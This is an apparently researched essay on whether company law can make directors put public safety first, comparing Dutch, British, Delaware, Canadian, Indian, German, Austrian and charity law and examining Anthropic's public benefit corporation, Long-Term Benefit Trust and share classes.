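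Article 25 of the draft European directive would have required directors of certain large companies to consider the consequences of their decisions for human rights, the climate and the environment in the short, medium and long term. Van Oostrum and Pool, in *Maatschappelijke due diligence en bestuurdersaansprakelijkheid*, thought it plausible that provisions like this would improve companies' conduct. The Netherlands had been waiting for this European duty, but the member states objected, and the directive adopted in 2024 left the article out.

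In April 2024 the Dutch lower house asked the government to work out a proposal for a "rentmeestervennootschap", or steward-owned company, according to PwC (2025). Grinwis, Zeedijk and colleagues proposed a study of how listed companies could better protect the public interest and their own continuity. In September 2025 Sneller went further and asked for a bill. In *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Sneller*, Sneller (2025) wanted the Civil Code to include the duty to promote lasting success, the duty of care towards those involved, and the Code's instruction to consider people and the environment and to weigh stakeholders' interests.

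Such a bill would make the law easier to find and bind unlisted companies to principles that the Code sets only for listed ones. This matters for AI because many developers go through their riskiest years before they list on a stock market. But Sneller asked that directors weigh the public interest against other interests, so the bill would not put it first.

### Writing a purpose into the articles

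The minister's experts saw no need for a law on statements of purpose, because Dutch companies can already write one into their articles and some have done so. Winter and colleagues distinguish this from a statement the board adopts on its own as part of its strategy. The board's own statement has some legal force, since the Enterprise Chamber could ask whether the company had lived up to it. A purpose in the articles has more force and needs the shareholders' approval. They give the French power company EDF as a good example. Its articles commit it to helping build a carbon-neutral energy future, which it turned into concrete targets for 2030.

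A Dutch AI developer could state in its articles that it exists to develop AI without endangering the public. This should help directors who delay a release out of caution, because Maeijer tied the company's interest to the goal it was meant to achieve, and the Cordial ruling recognised a company's own interest in obeying its articles. The directors could argue that they were pursuing the company's purpose, and would depend less on showing that the delay was good for business.

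It is less clear whether the articles could require directors to put safety above the lasting success of the business. They might, because the Supreme Court held that the company interest normally lies in that success but depends on the circumstances, and in a joint venture it let the owners' agreement help determine that interest. But the Civil Code binds directors to the interest of the business as well as the company, and the articles could not release them from their duty of care towards employees and creditors. A court would probably accept a clause that ruled out very dangerous releases more readily than one that required directors to sacrifice the business for any gain in safety.

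### "Customer first" at Dutch banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, Dutch banks tried to favour one interest by adopting a code of conduct, the Banking Code, which applied from 2010. Under the code, executive directors signed a declaration that they would carefully weigh the interests of customers, shareholders, employees and society, and in doing so put the customer's interest "centraal". English versions often translate this as putting the customer first.

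The literal meaning is closer to "at the centre", and the promise appears in a sentence about weighing interests. A strict ranking would not work for a bank, because borrowers would like to pay no interest and a bank that always put them first would lend for free and collapse. A workable rule would give customers' interests extra weight or forbid the bank to sell them products that harm them.

An AI developer's charter could have the same problem. If it promised to put safety "at the centre", investors could take this to mean that directors should consider safety, while engineers could take it to mean that safety concerns can block a decision. It would also matter whose safety the charter meant. A developer that put its customers first might release a dangerous model because customers wanted it.

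### Where the law does set an order

Specific rules are better at giving an interest priority. Timmerman describes how legislators and judges have gradually protected certain interests from the board's discretion. Creditors gained protection early, through rules from 1928 that preserve a company's capital. Employees gained works councils and the right of unions to request an inquiry. He sees a similar trend for the environment, human rights and diversity, and concludes that stakeholder thinking is becoming less optional.

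One rule for creditors shows how this can work. When shareholders of a BV vote to pay themselves a dividend, the payment needs the board's approval. Geels and de Groot explain that the board must refuse if it knows, or should reasonably foresee, that the company could not keep paying its debts afterwards. For this one decision, creditors come before shareholders, however much shareholders would gain. In the terms used earlier, this is a threshold rule with a narrow trigger. A rule of the same form could forbid a board to release a model if the board should foresee a serious danger to the public, although directors can predict next year's cash flow much better than they can predict a catastrophe.

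Timmerman's two newest examples have both lost force. The first was the EU's due diligence directive of June 2024, which requires large companies to look for and address harm to people and the environment in their own operations and among their suppliers. He drew attention to Article 22, which required these companies to adopt a plan for making their business compatible with limiting global warming to 1.5°C, and to make an effort to carry it out. A second directive postponed the dates from which the rules apply (Tweede Kamer, 2025). In December 2025 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to limit the directive to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in turnover, drop the climate plan, and give companies until July 2029 to comply. The directive contains no rules specific to AI safety, and many AI developers based in the EU would be too small for it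 to cover.

The other example was the climate case against Shell, in which the district court in The Hague ordered the company in May 2021 to reduce the net carbon emissions linked to its business by 45% between 2019 and 2030. The environmental group Milieudefensie had sued Shell under the general rule on unlawful acts, so it did not need to show that Shell's directors had breached their duty to the company. The order would still have limited the board's choice of strategy.

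The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024, and Milieudefensie took the case to the Supreme Court in 2025. The appeal judges agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but could not derive a percentage for one company from the available science. They also doubted that an order covering the fuel Shell sells would help the climate, because Shell could stop trading fuel made by others and competitors would take over those sales.

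A developer could make the same argument against an order to withhold a model if its rivals already sell a similar one, but it could hardly do so against an order to secure its own systems.

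## Where else has company law put one interest first?

In Britain, directors must put creditors first once their company is certain to collapse, and in Delaware they must put shareholders first once control of the company is for sale. Outside such situations, company law rarely ranks the interests directors must consider, and only charities must always put a public purpose first. Canada's highest court has expressly refused to set a ranking, and Indian and Austrian statutes mention the public without placing it above everyone else.

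| Rule | What comes first | When | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditor duty (UK) | Creditors as a group | Once an insolvent collapse is inevitable | The company, usually through a liquidator |
| Sale of control (Delaware) | The price shareholders get | Once control is for sale | Shareholders and rival bidders |
| Best interests of the corporation (Canada) | No fixed group | – | The company, or others with a court's permission |
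| Section 166(2) (India) | No fixed group | – | Mainly the state, through fines |
| Section 70 (Austria) | The good of the business | Always | The company |
| Charity law (England) | The charity's purpose | Always | Mainly public authorities |

### Creditors as insolvency nears

Shareholders of a healthy company bear its first losses, so they have a reason to be careful with its money. That reason disappears when the company owes more than it owns. Suppose a company has £10 million and owes £12 million. Its directors could put £8 million into a venture that has a 30% chance of making a £10 million profit and a 70% chance of losing the whole £8 million. On average the venture loses £2.6 million. But the shareholders, whose stake is worth nothing, would have £8 million if it succeeded and would be no worse off if it failed. The venture would reduce the amount creditors could recover from £10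 million to an average of £5 million.

In *BTI 2014 LLC (Appellant) v Sequana SA and others (Respondents)* (2022), the UK Supreme Court considered for the first time when directors must protect creditors' interests. In May 2009 the directors of a company named AWA paid a €135 million dividend to its only shareholder, Sequana. AWA was solvent, but the size of its pollution costs and the value of its insurance were uncertain. It went into insolvent administration almost ten years later. BTI, which had acquired AWA's legal claims, argued that the directors should have considered the creditors because there had been a real risk of insolvency.

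All five judges rejected the claim. They agreed that the section 172 duty to promote the company's success for its members changes as insolvency approaches, because the company's interests then include those of its creditors as a whole. According to the majority, this happens once directors know or should know that the company is insolvent or nearly so, or that it will probably enter insolvent liquidation or administration, and a real risk of insolvency is not enough.

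Even then, directors must at first balance creditors' interests against shareholders', giving creditors' interests more weight as the company's difficulties grow. Creditors' interests become paramount only when an insolvent liquidation or administration is inevitable, because shareholders then have nothing of value left in the company.

Lord Briggs, quoted in Enyo Law (2022), told directors to give creditors' interests "appropriate weight" in the period before a company collapses. A few months later, ClientEarth used the same phrase about climate risk in its unsuccessful claim against Shell. Decades of case law supported protecting creditors, and the *Companies Act 2006* expressly allows for it.

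Phillips, Arnold and Kok, in *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA*, think the case did not have the right facts to settle many of the finer questions about this "twilight zone". Tjio objects that the duty may begin too late to help creditors, employees or the environment. AWA illustrates his point, since shareholders may have taken most of the money out of a company by the time pollution costs make its failure probable.

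Directors owe this duty to the company, so creditors cannot sue them directly for breaching it. But when a company goes into liquidation, the liquidator takes over from the board and can sue the former directors on the company's behalf. Shareholders cannot vote to forgive a breach of this duty, as they can with many other breaches.

### Shareholders when control is for sale

Delaware law makes a similar change of priorities, in favour of shareholders. In 1985 Pantry Pride tried to buy the cosmetics company Revlon, planning to sell parts of it to pay for the purchase. Revlon's board thought the price far too low and resisted, partly by swapping 10 million of the company's shares for notes, a form of debt. When Pantry Pride raised its bid, the board looked for another buyer and chose the investment firm Forstmann Little.

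The sale to Forstmann required Revlon to waive some of the notes' protections. The notes fell in value, and their holders threatened to sue the directors. The board then agreed to a deal in which Forstmann would support the notes' value and get a "lock-up", an agreement that effectively ended the bidding. Forstmann offered $57.25 a share, and Pantry Pride offered $56.25.

In *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (1986), the Supreme Court of Delaware upheld an order blocking the deal. It accepted the board's early resistance, because a board defending a company may consider groups such as lenders as long as shareholders also benefit. But Pantry Pride's bids of $50 and then $53 had made the break-up of the company inevitable, and the board's decision to authorise talks with other buyers showed that it recognised Revlon was for sale. From then on, the directors were "auctioneers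 charged with getting the best price". They could not favour the noteholders, whose contract already fixed their rights. The court also noted that the deal protected the directors from the noteholders' lawsuit.

Later cases defined more precisely when the duty applies. Faegre Drinker's *Revlon Duties* (2022), a law-firm guide updated in June 2026, lists a sale for cash, an active bidding process and a clear break-up among the events that can trigger it. Rejecting an unsolicited offer because of the board's own strategic plan does not trigger it, nor does a merger paid for in the shares of a widely held public company. When the duty applies, directors need not accept the highest bid if it may fall through, but they must put the value shareholders receive ahead of their other plans for the company.

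If an AI developer that was an ordinary Delaware corporation decided to sell itself for cash, its board could not accept a lower bid for the sake of public safety, even if that bidder would test new models more carefully. The board could still decide not to sell the company at all.

### Canada refuses to rank

In *BCE v 1976 Debentureholders*, the Supreme Court of Canada declined to adopt this Delaware rule as a general order of priority. In 2007 a group led by the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan agreed to buy BCE, the parent of the telephone company Bell Canada, for about $52 billion. Shareholders would get roughly 40% more than the earlier market price, but Bell Canada would have to guarantee about $30 billion of debt. Its existing bonds lost around 20% of their value, and bondholders went to court.

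The Quebec Court of Appeal sided with the bondholders, saying that the directors should have looked for a deal that paid shareholders well without hurting bondholders. The Supreme Court reversed this decision in June 2008. It found that all three bids for BCE relied on heavy borrowing, and that there was no evidence the board could have found one that didn't. It held that the board had done enough by considering the bondholders and promising to honour their contracts.

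BCE's side had also argued that the Delaware cases put shareholders above creditors. The judges let the sale go ahead but rejected this argument. They held that no group's interests automatically prevail, and that directors must use their judgment to serve the corporation "viewed as a good corporate citizen". Canadian directors owe the corporation the same duty when bankruptcy is near as at any other time, so the British creditor rule has no direct Canadian equivalent.

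In 2019, Parliament wrote this approach into the *Canada Business Corporations Act* (1985), under which directors "may consider" the interests of shareholders, employees, pensioners, creditors, consumers and governments, as well as the environment and the corporation's long-term interests. The list is open-ended, so directors can also consider public safety, but nothing requires them to.

Canada lets a wider range of people go to court. Besides derivative claims, it has an "oppression" remedy, which protects the reasonable expectations of shareholders, creditors, directors and officers, among others, against unfair treatment. When judges decide whether an expectation was reasonable, they consider whether the claimant could have protected itself. This counted against BCE's bondholders, which were mostly large financial institutions and could have negotiated a contract that covered a takeover.

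### India's list without an order

Section 166(2) of India's Companies Act goes further than the Canadian law by requiring directors to serve the interests of employees, the community and the environment. The law firm Bhatt & Joshi Associates notes in *Corporate Social Responsibility Must Include Environmental Responsibility* that directors must also promote the company's objects for the benefit of its members as a whole. The section gives no guidance on what directors should do when these aims conflict.

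In December 2025 India's Supreme Court discussed the section in *MK Ranjitsinh v Union of India*, a case about the endangered great Indian bustard. The judges said the section had "dismantled" the old view that directors primarily serve shareholders, and they called the new duty fiduciary, meaning a duty of loyalty like a trustee's. But these remarks were not part of the binding reasoning, and the judges did not say whether the community's or the shareholders' interests should come first when they conflict.

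In *MK Ranjitsinh and the Erroneous "Expansion" of Fiduciary Duties in Indian Law*, Bhaduri (2026) thinks the judges were wrong to call the duty in section 166(2) fiduciary. Under a rule from an English case of 1840, a trust needs beneficiaries whom a court can identify. A court can identify a company's shareholders but not the members of "the community", and the environment is not a person. Bhaduri therefore reads the section as creating a public law duty, which the state enforces by fining directors. The maximum fine is 500,000 rupees, or a few thousand dollars, which would do little to deter the directors of a large AI developer.

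Private enforcement looks doubtful too. The Act doesn't mention derivative claims for breach of directors' duties, and in 2018 the Delhi High Court questioned whether common-law derivative claims survive where the Act provides another remedy. Bhaduri expects courts to stop directors who enrich themselves, but not those who pursue a bad strategy and defend it as good for the community. The International Bar Association's *Boardroom promises to courtroom realities* describes environmental and social standards for Indian companies as under-enforced.

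### The public interest in German and Austrian law

Germany wrote the public interest into directors' duties in 1937, although Bhaduri calls India's later Act the first in the world to adopt a stakeholder view of the company explicitly. Section 70 of Germany's 1937 Companies Act required the management board to run the company for the good of the business and its workforce and for the common benefit of "Volk und Reich" (people and empire), and did not mention shareholders.

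The National Socialist government passed this Act four years after taking power. The wording echoed the party's slogan that the common good comes before private good, and the Act's term for the workforce, "Gefolgschaft", meant a body of followers. By default, the board's chair could overrule the other directors, which followed the regime's leadership principle. Some of the Act's ideas predated Nazi rule. The industrialist Walther Rathenau had argued during the First World War that large companies served more than their shareholders, and officials had drafted company law reforms before 1933. But a dictatorship decided what the common benefit was, and directors who disagreed had no independent authority to appeal to.

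The slogan ranked the common good first, but section 70 listed its goals without ranking them. West Germany dropped the list in its Companies Act of 1965, under which the management board runs the company on its own responsibility. The government explained that boards obviously had to consider shareholders, employees and the public, so the law did not need to state this. The reform therefore did not require directors to put shareholders first. A state authority can still ask a court to dissolve a company whose managers endanger the common good by breaking the law, if the supervisory board and shareholders fail to remove them.

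The German Act applied in Austria after the annexation of 1938, and Austria kept a rewritten version of section 70 in its own Companies Act of 1965. An Austrian management board must run the company as the good of the business requires, taking into account the interests of shareholders and employees and the public interest. Austrian scholars generally think the board's goal is the good of the business, and that it must weigh the three other interests in deciding how to pursue that goal. They disagree about whether shareholders' interests deserve extra weight. Austrian courts have not interpreted the section as putting the public interest first.

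In practice this is close to Dutch law. An Austrian AI developer's board could not ignore a danger to the public, whereas a Dutch board might have to connect that danger with the business before considering it. But Austrian directors would still have to ask whether a costly delay was good for the business, and an ordinary member of the public could not sue them if they decided wrongly.

### Charities put their purpose first

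The directors of a charity must use its money and powers to further its purpose. They may pay staff well, charge for services or invest for profit, but only to serve that purpose. An English charity must also exist for the public benefit, and it has no shareholders to receive dividends. OpenAI began as a nonprofit of this general kind under American law.

This duty can stop a board from doing something that looks better for the public. In 1999 the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital wanted to sell its buildings, close its hospital and use the money to run clinics in poorer parts of New York. The state's attorney general opposed the sale, and a judge refused to approve it. The judge held that a charity's board must stay faithful to the charity's purpose, and that this board had not shown that the sale would promote that purpose.

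Charity directors still have to weigh interests within their charity's purpose. A cancer charity can spend money on today's patients or on research that might save more people in thirty years, and its purpose may not settle which the board should choose. An AI developer whose purpose was to benefit humanity would face the same problem on a much larger scale.

English charity law also answers Bhaduri's point about beneficiaries. A charitable trust can be valid even if nobody can list the people it is meant to help, because the Attorney General can go to court on the public's behalf. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities, can investigate them and remove trustees for serious misconduct. Other people with an interest in a charity can sometimes sue, but they usually need permission.

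### What could carry over to AI safety?

A safety priority could grow stronger as danger increases, just as the British duty to creditors grows stronger as insolvency approaches. The board would weigh safety against profit at low risks, give safety more weight as the risk rose, and put it first once the risk passed some level. But the trigger would have to be far lower than the one in *Sequana*. In the earlier release example, the most dangerous option had a 0.3% risk of causing $500 billion of harm, so a duty that began only when disaster was probable would not affect that decision.

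Lenders can accept a late trigger more easily than the public can. They know borrowers sometimes fail, and they can charge interest for the risk or demand security. The judges in *Revlon* and *BCE* held the bondholders to the contracts they had made. People whom an AI model might kill have made no contract with its developer, and future people cannot make one. The reasons for refusing bondholders extra protection therefore don't apply to either group.

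The measurements these rules rely on are harder to copy. Accountants can compare a company's debts with its assets, though AWA's uncertain pollution costs show that this is sometimes difficult, and Delaware judges can compare two bids in dollars. Catastrophic risk has no comparable measure, so directors could easily persuade themselves that it had not yet reached the trigger.

A sale of control is easier to recognise, so a safety priority might work better with a trigger of that kind. A charter could name events such as the start of a large training run, the first use of a model by the company's staff, its release to the public or a failed safety test. None of these requires anyone to agree on a probability. But companies can sometimes get around such triggers. Paying for a merger in shares can keep it outside the *Revlon* rule, and a developer could similarly avoid a trigger for "release"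 by calling a launch a trial.

A charter could also borrow the British rule that shareholders cannot forgive a breach of the creditor duty. Without this rule, investors who wanted an early launch could promise in advance to excuse the directors, and the safety priority would bind the board only while investors supported it.

Creditors are also easier to compensate than the public would be, because they are usually still there after a company fails, with debts of a known size and a liquidator to pursue the money. A claim for damages years after an AI catastrophe would come too late for most of its victims. Judges would have to block the dangerous decision before it took effect, as they did with the Revlon deal, and somebody would have to ask them in time. Future people can't ask, so a public official would have to act for them, as the Attorney General does for a charity's beneficiaries.

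That official would need a narrow task. Germany's experience shows the danger of letting the state direct companies in the name of an undefined common benefit. A duty to prevent catastrophic harm from a company's own models would be much harder for an official to abuse, and a court could check whether the danger was real. The duty would also leave directors free to run the rest of the business as they thought best.

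## What does balancing require of Anthropic's directors?

Anthropic's directors must balance investors' returns, a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects, and the law does not rank the three. The company's share structure gives most of the power over the board to its seven founders and a trust with no financial stake. This changes who does the balancing and may lead the board to give safety more weight than an ordinary board would, but it doesn't require directors to put safety above revenue.

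### Three interests in no set order

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that Delaware introduced in 2013. The rules are in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*. Section 362 requires such a company to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, or charter. Section 365 requires the board to run the company in a manner that balances:

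1. the stockholders' financial interests
2. the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects
3. the public benefit named in the charter.

Neither section contains weights for the competing interests or a method for settling conflicts between them. The balancing duty is still a real change from Delaware's usual shareholder primacy, because Anthropic's directors may protect strangers for the strangers' own sake.

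The second interest is very broad for an AI developer, whose conduct could materially affect almost anyone. The statute does not specify whether it includes people not yet born. The third interest depends on the charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026), the document US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, gives the charter's purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...".

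That purpose mentions the long term, which most company charters don't, but it is a mission rather than a safety rule. Directors could stress the word "responsible" to justify delaying a model, or "development" and the benefit to humanity to justify releasing it. Delaware would have allowed a narrower purpose. Section 362 defines a public benefit as a positive effect or a "reduction of negative effects", so a charter could name only the prevention of catastrophic harm. Even then, directors would have to balance that purpose against the other two interests.

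A board that looked only at profit would breach the duty to balance. A board that always chose the safest option, regardless of the effect on other interests, would arguably breach it too. A cap on risk is easier to reconcile with the statute, because directors could say that they had balanced the interests when they set the cap. Nearly two dozen public benefit corporations have listed their shares or plan to, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, but Delaware case law on their directors' duties remains scarce.

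### What a court would check

Section 365(b) protects even directors who balance badly. A decision that involves balancing satisfies their duties to the company and its stockholders if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition excludes only decisions that no sensible person would make.

In the release example above, boards that gave public harm different weights reached different decisions. If each board had studied the danger and had no conflict of interest, a Delaware court would almost certainly protect them all. It might even protect a board that waited a year and made a loss, if the directors had good reason to distrust their risk estimates.

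Under section 365(c), owning shares does not by itself stop a director from being "disinterested" in a balancing decision, unless it would also create a conflict of interest in an ordinary company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a director, held about 245 million shares in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They were worth about $20 billion at the $83 price of the November share sale. He could probably still count as disinterested when the board decides whether to delay a model. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens his financial incentive, but he would still keep about $4 billion from these shares.

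The same subsection limits the consequences of failing to balance. If directors have no conflict of interest, the failure doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith under the rules on excusing directors from damages and covering their costs, "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". A company could use this exception to make the duty stricter, which would give its directors more reason to take balancing seriously, though they would still be free to decide how much weight to give each interest.

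Directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit, and only stockholders with large enough holdings can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. The company must report to stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The report must include objectives, standards for measuring progress, facts and an assessment. But the board chooses the objectives and standards, so a developer could report on how many scientists use its models and say little about the chance of a disaster. The statute allows a charter to require publication or an outside standard, but does not require either.

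### A sale to the lower bidder

In *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management* (2026), Delaware's Court of Chancery decided for the first time how the balancing duty applies when a company is for sale. Under the *Revlon* rule, an ordinary board selling a company must seek the best price for shareholders. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports that the court found this rule inconsistent with section 365. Directors of a public benefit corporation need not pursue the highest price to the exclusion of the company's purpose and the people it affects.

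So if Anthropic were for sale, its board could accept a lower bid from a buyer it trusted to test new models more carefully. It could also take the higher bid after considering the danger of less careful testing. The ruling removed the priority for stockholders without giving priority to the public benefit, and left directors to weigh the interests involved.

In an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, but Gadinis says that refusing Musk's offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Gadinis may go too far, since the *Revlon* rule would have applied only once the company was for sale.

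### The warning to investors

Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, and trading was due to start the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The company sold about 956 million new shares for roughly $79 billion before fees, and existing holders sold another 24 million shares.

The company warned buyers that it might not always put them first. In a draft of the filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, it said that its decisions may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests and business performance" and so reduce the value of the shares. The mention of long-term interests is unusual because the standard business case for safety is that caution is profitable in the long run, and the company told investors that it might not be. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that Anthropic told investors it might delay or abandon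 opportunities for the sake of its public purpose.

These warnings help a cautious board, because investors who bought at $83 cannot easily claim that a costly delay surprised them. But companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a warning that the board may sacrifice profit does not commit it to doing so. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He takes it to mean that Anthropic will not slow the most advanced AI development on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together.

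Anthropic's finances also affect how freely the board can balance interests. In Weiss's hypothetical, an investor gets a dangerous product released by threatening to cut off all funding. Nobody could easily put that kind of pressure on Anthropic, which had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, before the share sale. However, Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate that the company owes about $450 billion under cloud computing contracts over the next seven to ten years, and that it cannot cancel most of them. With those bills, the board would find a long pause in sales hard to afford even if no investor objected.

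### Five classes of shares

Most companies give more votes to people who own more shares. Anthropic separates votes from money with five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes certain directors | No |
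| F | Founder LLC, a company the founders run | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees, none with a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic says the trust's job is to help ensure that the company balances its goals responsibly. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader. According to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, its members also include the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and, since October 2026, the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

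The single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, however many Class A shares the company issues. The seven founders decide together how to vote it. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that each has one vote and a majority usually decides, though some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders. Amodei therefore needs the support of at least three other founders to control the vote. Public investors can outvote the founders only when the founders are divided.

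### The seventh seat

Anthropic's board has seven seats. According to some accounts, including Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), the trust fills four of them outright. The Associated Press reports instead that the trust elects three directors by itself and stockholders elect another three, with the founders holding the majority of the votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

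The second account is probably right. The registration statement's cover says the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. That wording is consistent with there being four Class T seats, one of which has a special rule. Mowshowitz also notes that one of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the rest.

The difference matters because four votes make a majority. If the trust could fill four seats alone, it could replace most of the board with people who would stop a dangerous release. With three seats and a nomination, it needs the founders' cooperation to do that. The founders likewise can fill only three seats without the trust.

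According to a Reuters report on KSL, the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to appoint its president, Daniela Amodei, a founder and the chief executive's sister, to the committee. Her position there gives her a say over the trust's fourth seat.

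A vacancy could favour the founders further. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October 2026 one of the trust's four seats was empty and the charter let the chief executive break ties on the board. If the tie-break survived the listing, Dario Amodei would decide tied votes on a board with three directors from each side.

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, set strategy or block a release. It can replace some of the people who do those things, but the directors it elects have the same balancing duty as the others. A Class T director who thinks a release is too dangerous can vote against it, but section 365 doesn't rank that director's view above a colleague's concern for revenue. Two of the trust's directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, which could give them better information about danger than most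 directors have.

It is also unclear which releases the board decides. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for the company to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Under section 365 the board has authority over the company's business, but it can leave release decisions to executives. The trust's directors would then be too late to influence a release unless they insisted on hearing about it beforehand.

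### Who can override the trust?

Stockholders have had a way to override the trustees since before the listing. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* collects the public statements about it. The legal scholar John Morley and colleagues described a "failsafe" that let a supermajority of stockholders amend the trust and its powers, and Anthropic confirmed that this did not need the trustees' consent. As the post's title suggests, this could leave the trust with little real power. The trustees are supposed to resist investors, but they may hesitate to do so if those investors can abolish the trust.

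The clause does not seem to be in the charter, where Loops found no provision that would have let stockholders override the trust before the listing. The charter allowed the company to turn the Class T share into common stock, but only if the trust agreed and several classes of stockholders approved by large majorities. Any power to act without the trustees must therefore be in the trust's governing agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

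The listing seems to have changed who can use such a power. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees presumably do so through Class E stock, which carries votes only on limited matters. He says employees receive this stock almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those with the most votes would have given up the most money. That makes a purely selfish override less likely. But many employees also own shares that would lose value if the trust's directors stopped a major product, and their jobs depend on the company's growth.

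Outside investors appear to have less power over the trust than before. Frazier is concerned about the trustees' character. He calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" and notes that the founders helped choose the first trustees. The founders' involvement could preserve the company's mission, or leave the trustees too close to the people they oversee. An override that needs the support of both founders and employees protects the trust against a hostile fund manager, but much less against founders who have changed their minds and persuaded their staff.

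### When the founders leave

The founders' control can continue after most of them are no longer eligible. Libnanews reports that the Class F share begins to expire only after there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. The company takes the share back without paying for it after another 450 days, so the whole process takes about a year and a half. While three founders remain, two of them would normally be enough to direct 50.1% of the vote.

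After that, Class A stockholders elect the directors the trust does not choose. The trust can still appoint directors if its Class T share is still in place. The board also divides into three groups with three-year terms that end in different years. This slows a hostile buyer, who could replace only some directors at each annual meeting. Employees' Class E shares expire with the Class F share, so a combined vote of founders and employees could no longer override the trust.

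Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. He thinks it looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The four trustees named above have impressive careers, but none is best known for work on AI safety. Weiss warned that outsiders may miss dangers that insiders would see, and the trust would gain most of its power just as the people who know the technology best were leaving.

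Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its Class T stock. Reuters reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose, even if someone with no commitment to that purpose obtained the stock. The new holder would choose those directors, but their duty to balance would be the same.

### Is it wise to leave the weights open?

Anthropic justifies this structure by pointing to the people who apply it. In its filing, it calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and says that the trustees' independence lets them ensure the company strikes the right balance. The company also wants to keep flexibility in case circumstances change. This is reasonable because few people can predict how the technology will develop, and a cap that looked sensible in 2021 might have been far too strict or too loose by 2026. Flexible weights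 also let a board respond to a danger nobody had listed in advance.

The company also describes AI capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing". Where this is true, the board has little to balance, because safer models sell better and revenue pays for safety research. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly. For example, she says, Chinese models with fewer restrictions could tempt American developers to loosen their own. She also fears that people in Silicon Valley are so convinced they are doing good that they may not ask how to measure it.

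Kreps's point is the more important one for a safety priority, since a priority matters only when interests conflict. Gadinis doubts that the trust could do much in such a conflict, because removing directors takes effort and the trust might not be able to remove a majority. He has more faith in the publicity that comes with a listing, because investors and reporters will keep asking the company questions. Publicity could expose a bad decision, though many of the questions will be about revenue.

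Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for some dangers, but the company can amend it. A fixed limit in the charter would be harder to change under pressure. It could forbid releases above a stated level of danger and leave every other decision to the board, which would preserve most of the flexibility Anthropic wants.

### Developers organised as ordinary companies

Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary Delaware corporation. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 listing, but the motto was not legally binding, and critics say Google abandoned it. Anthropic's board could not simply drop the company's purpose in the same way, because the purpose is in its charter and section 365 requires directors to consider it.

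An ordinary corporation and a public benefit corporation may still often make the same decision. Reuters reported that investors expected Anthropic to be worth $1.5 trillion. At that value, even an ordinary board would wait three months in the release example. But shareholders would bear less than a tenth of the damage from a disaster as costly as the coronavirus pandemic. An ordinary board could count only that part and any other harm to the business, while a public benefit corporation's board could count all the damage.

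Founder control is common at ordinary companies too, and it protects the public only if the founders want it to. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of its votes. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the issue at its annual meetings. Zuckerberg's control insulated the company from shareholder pressure for safety. Anthropic's founders have similar protection from investors, and the trust is the main internal check on how they use it.

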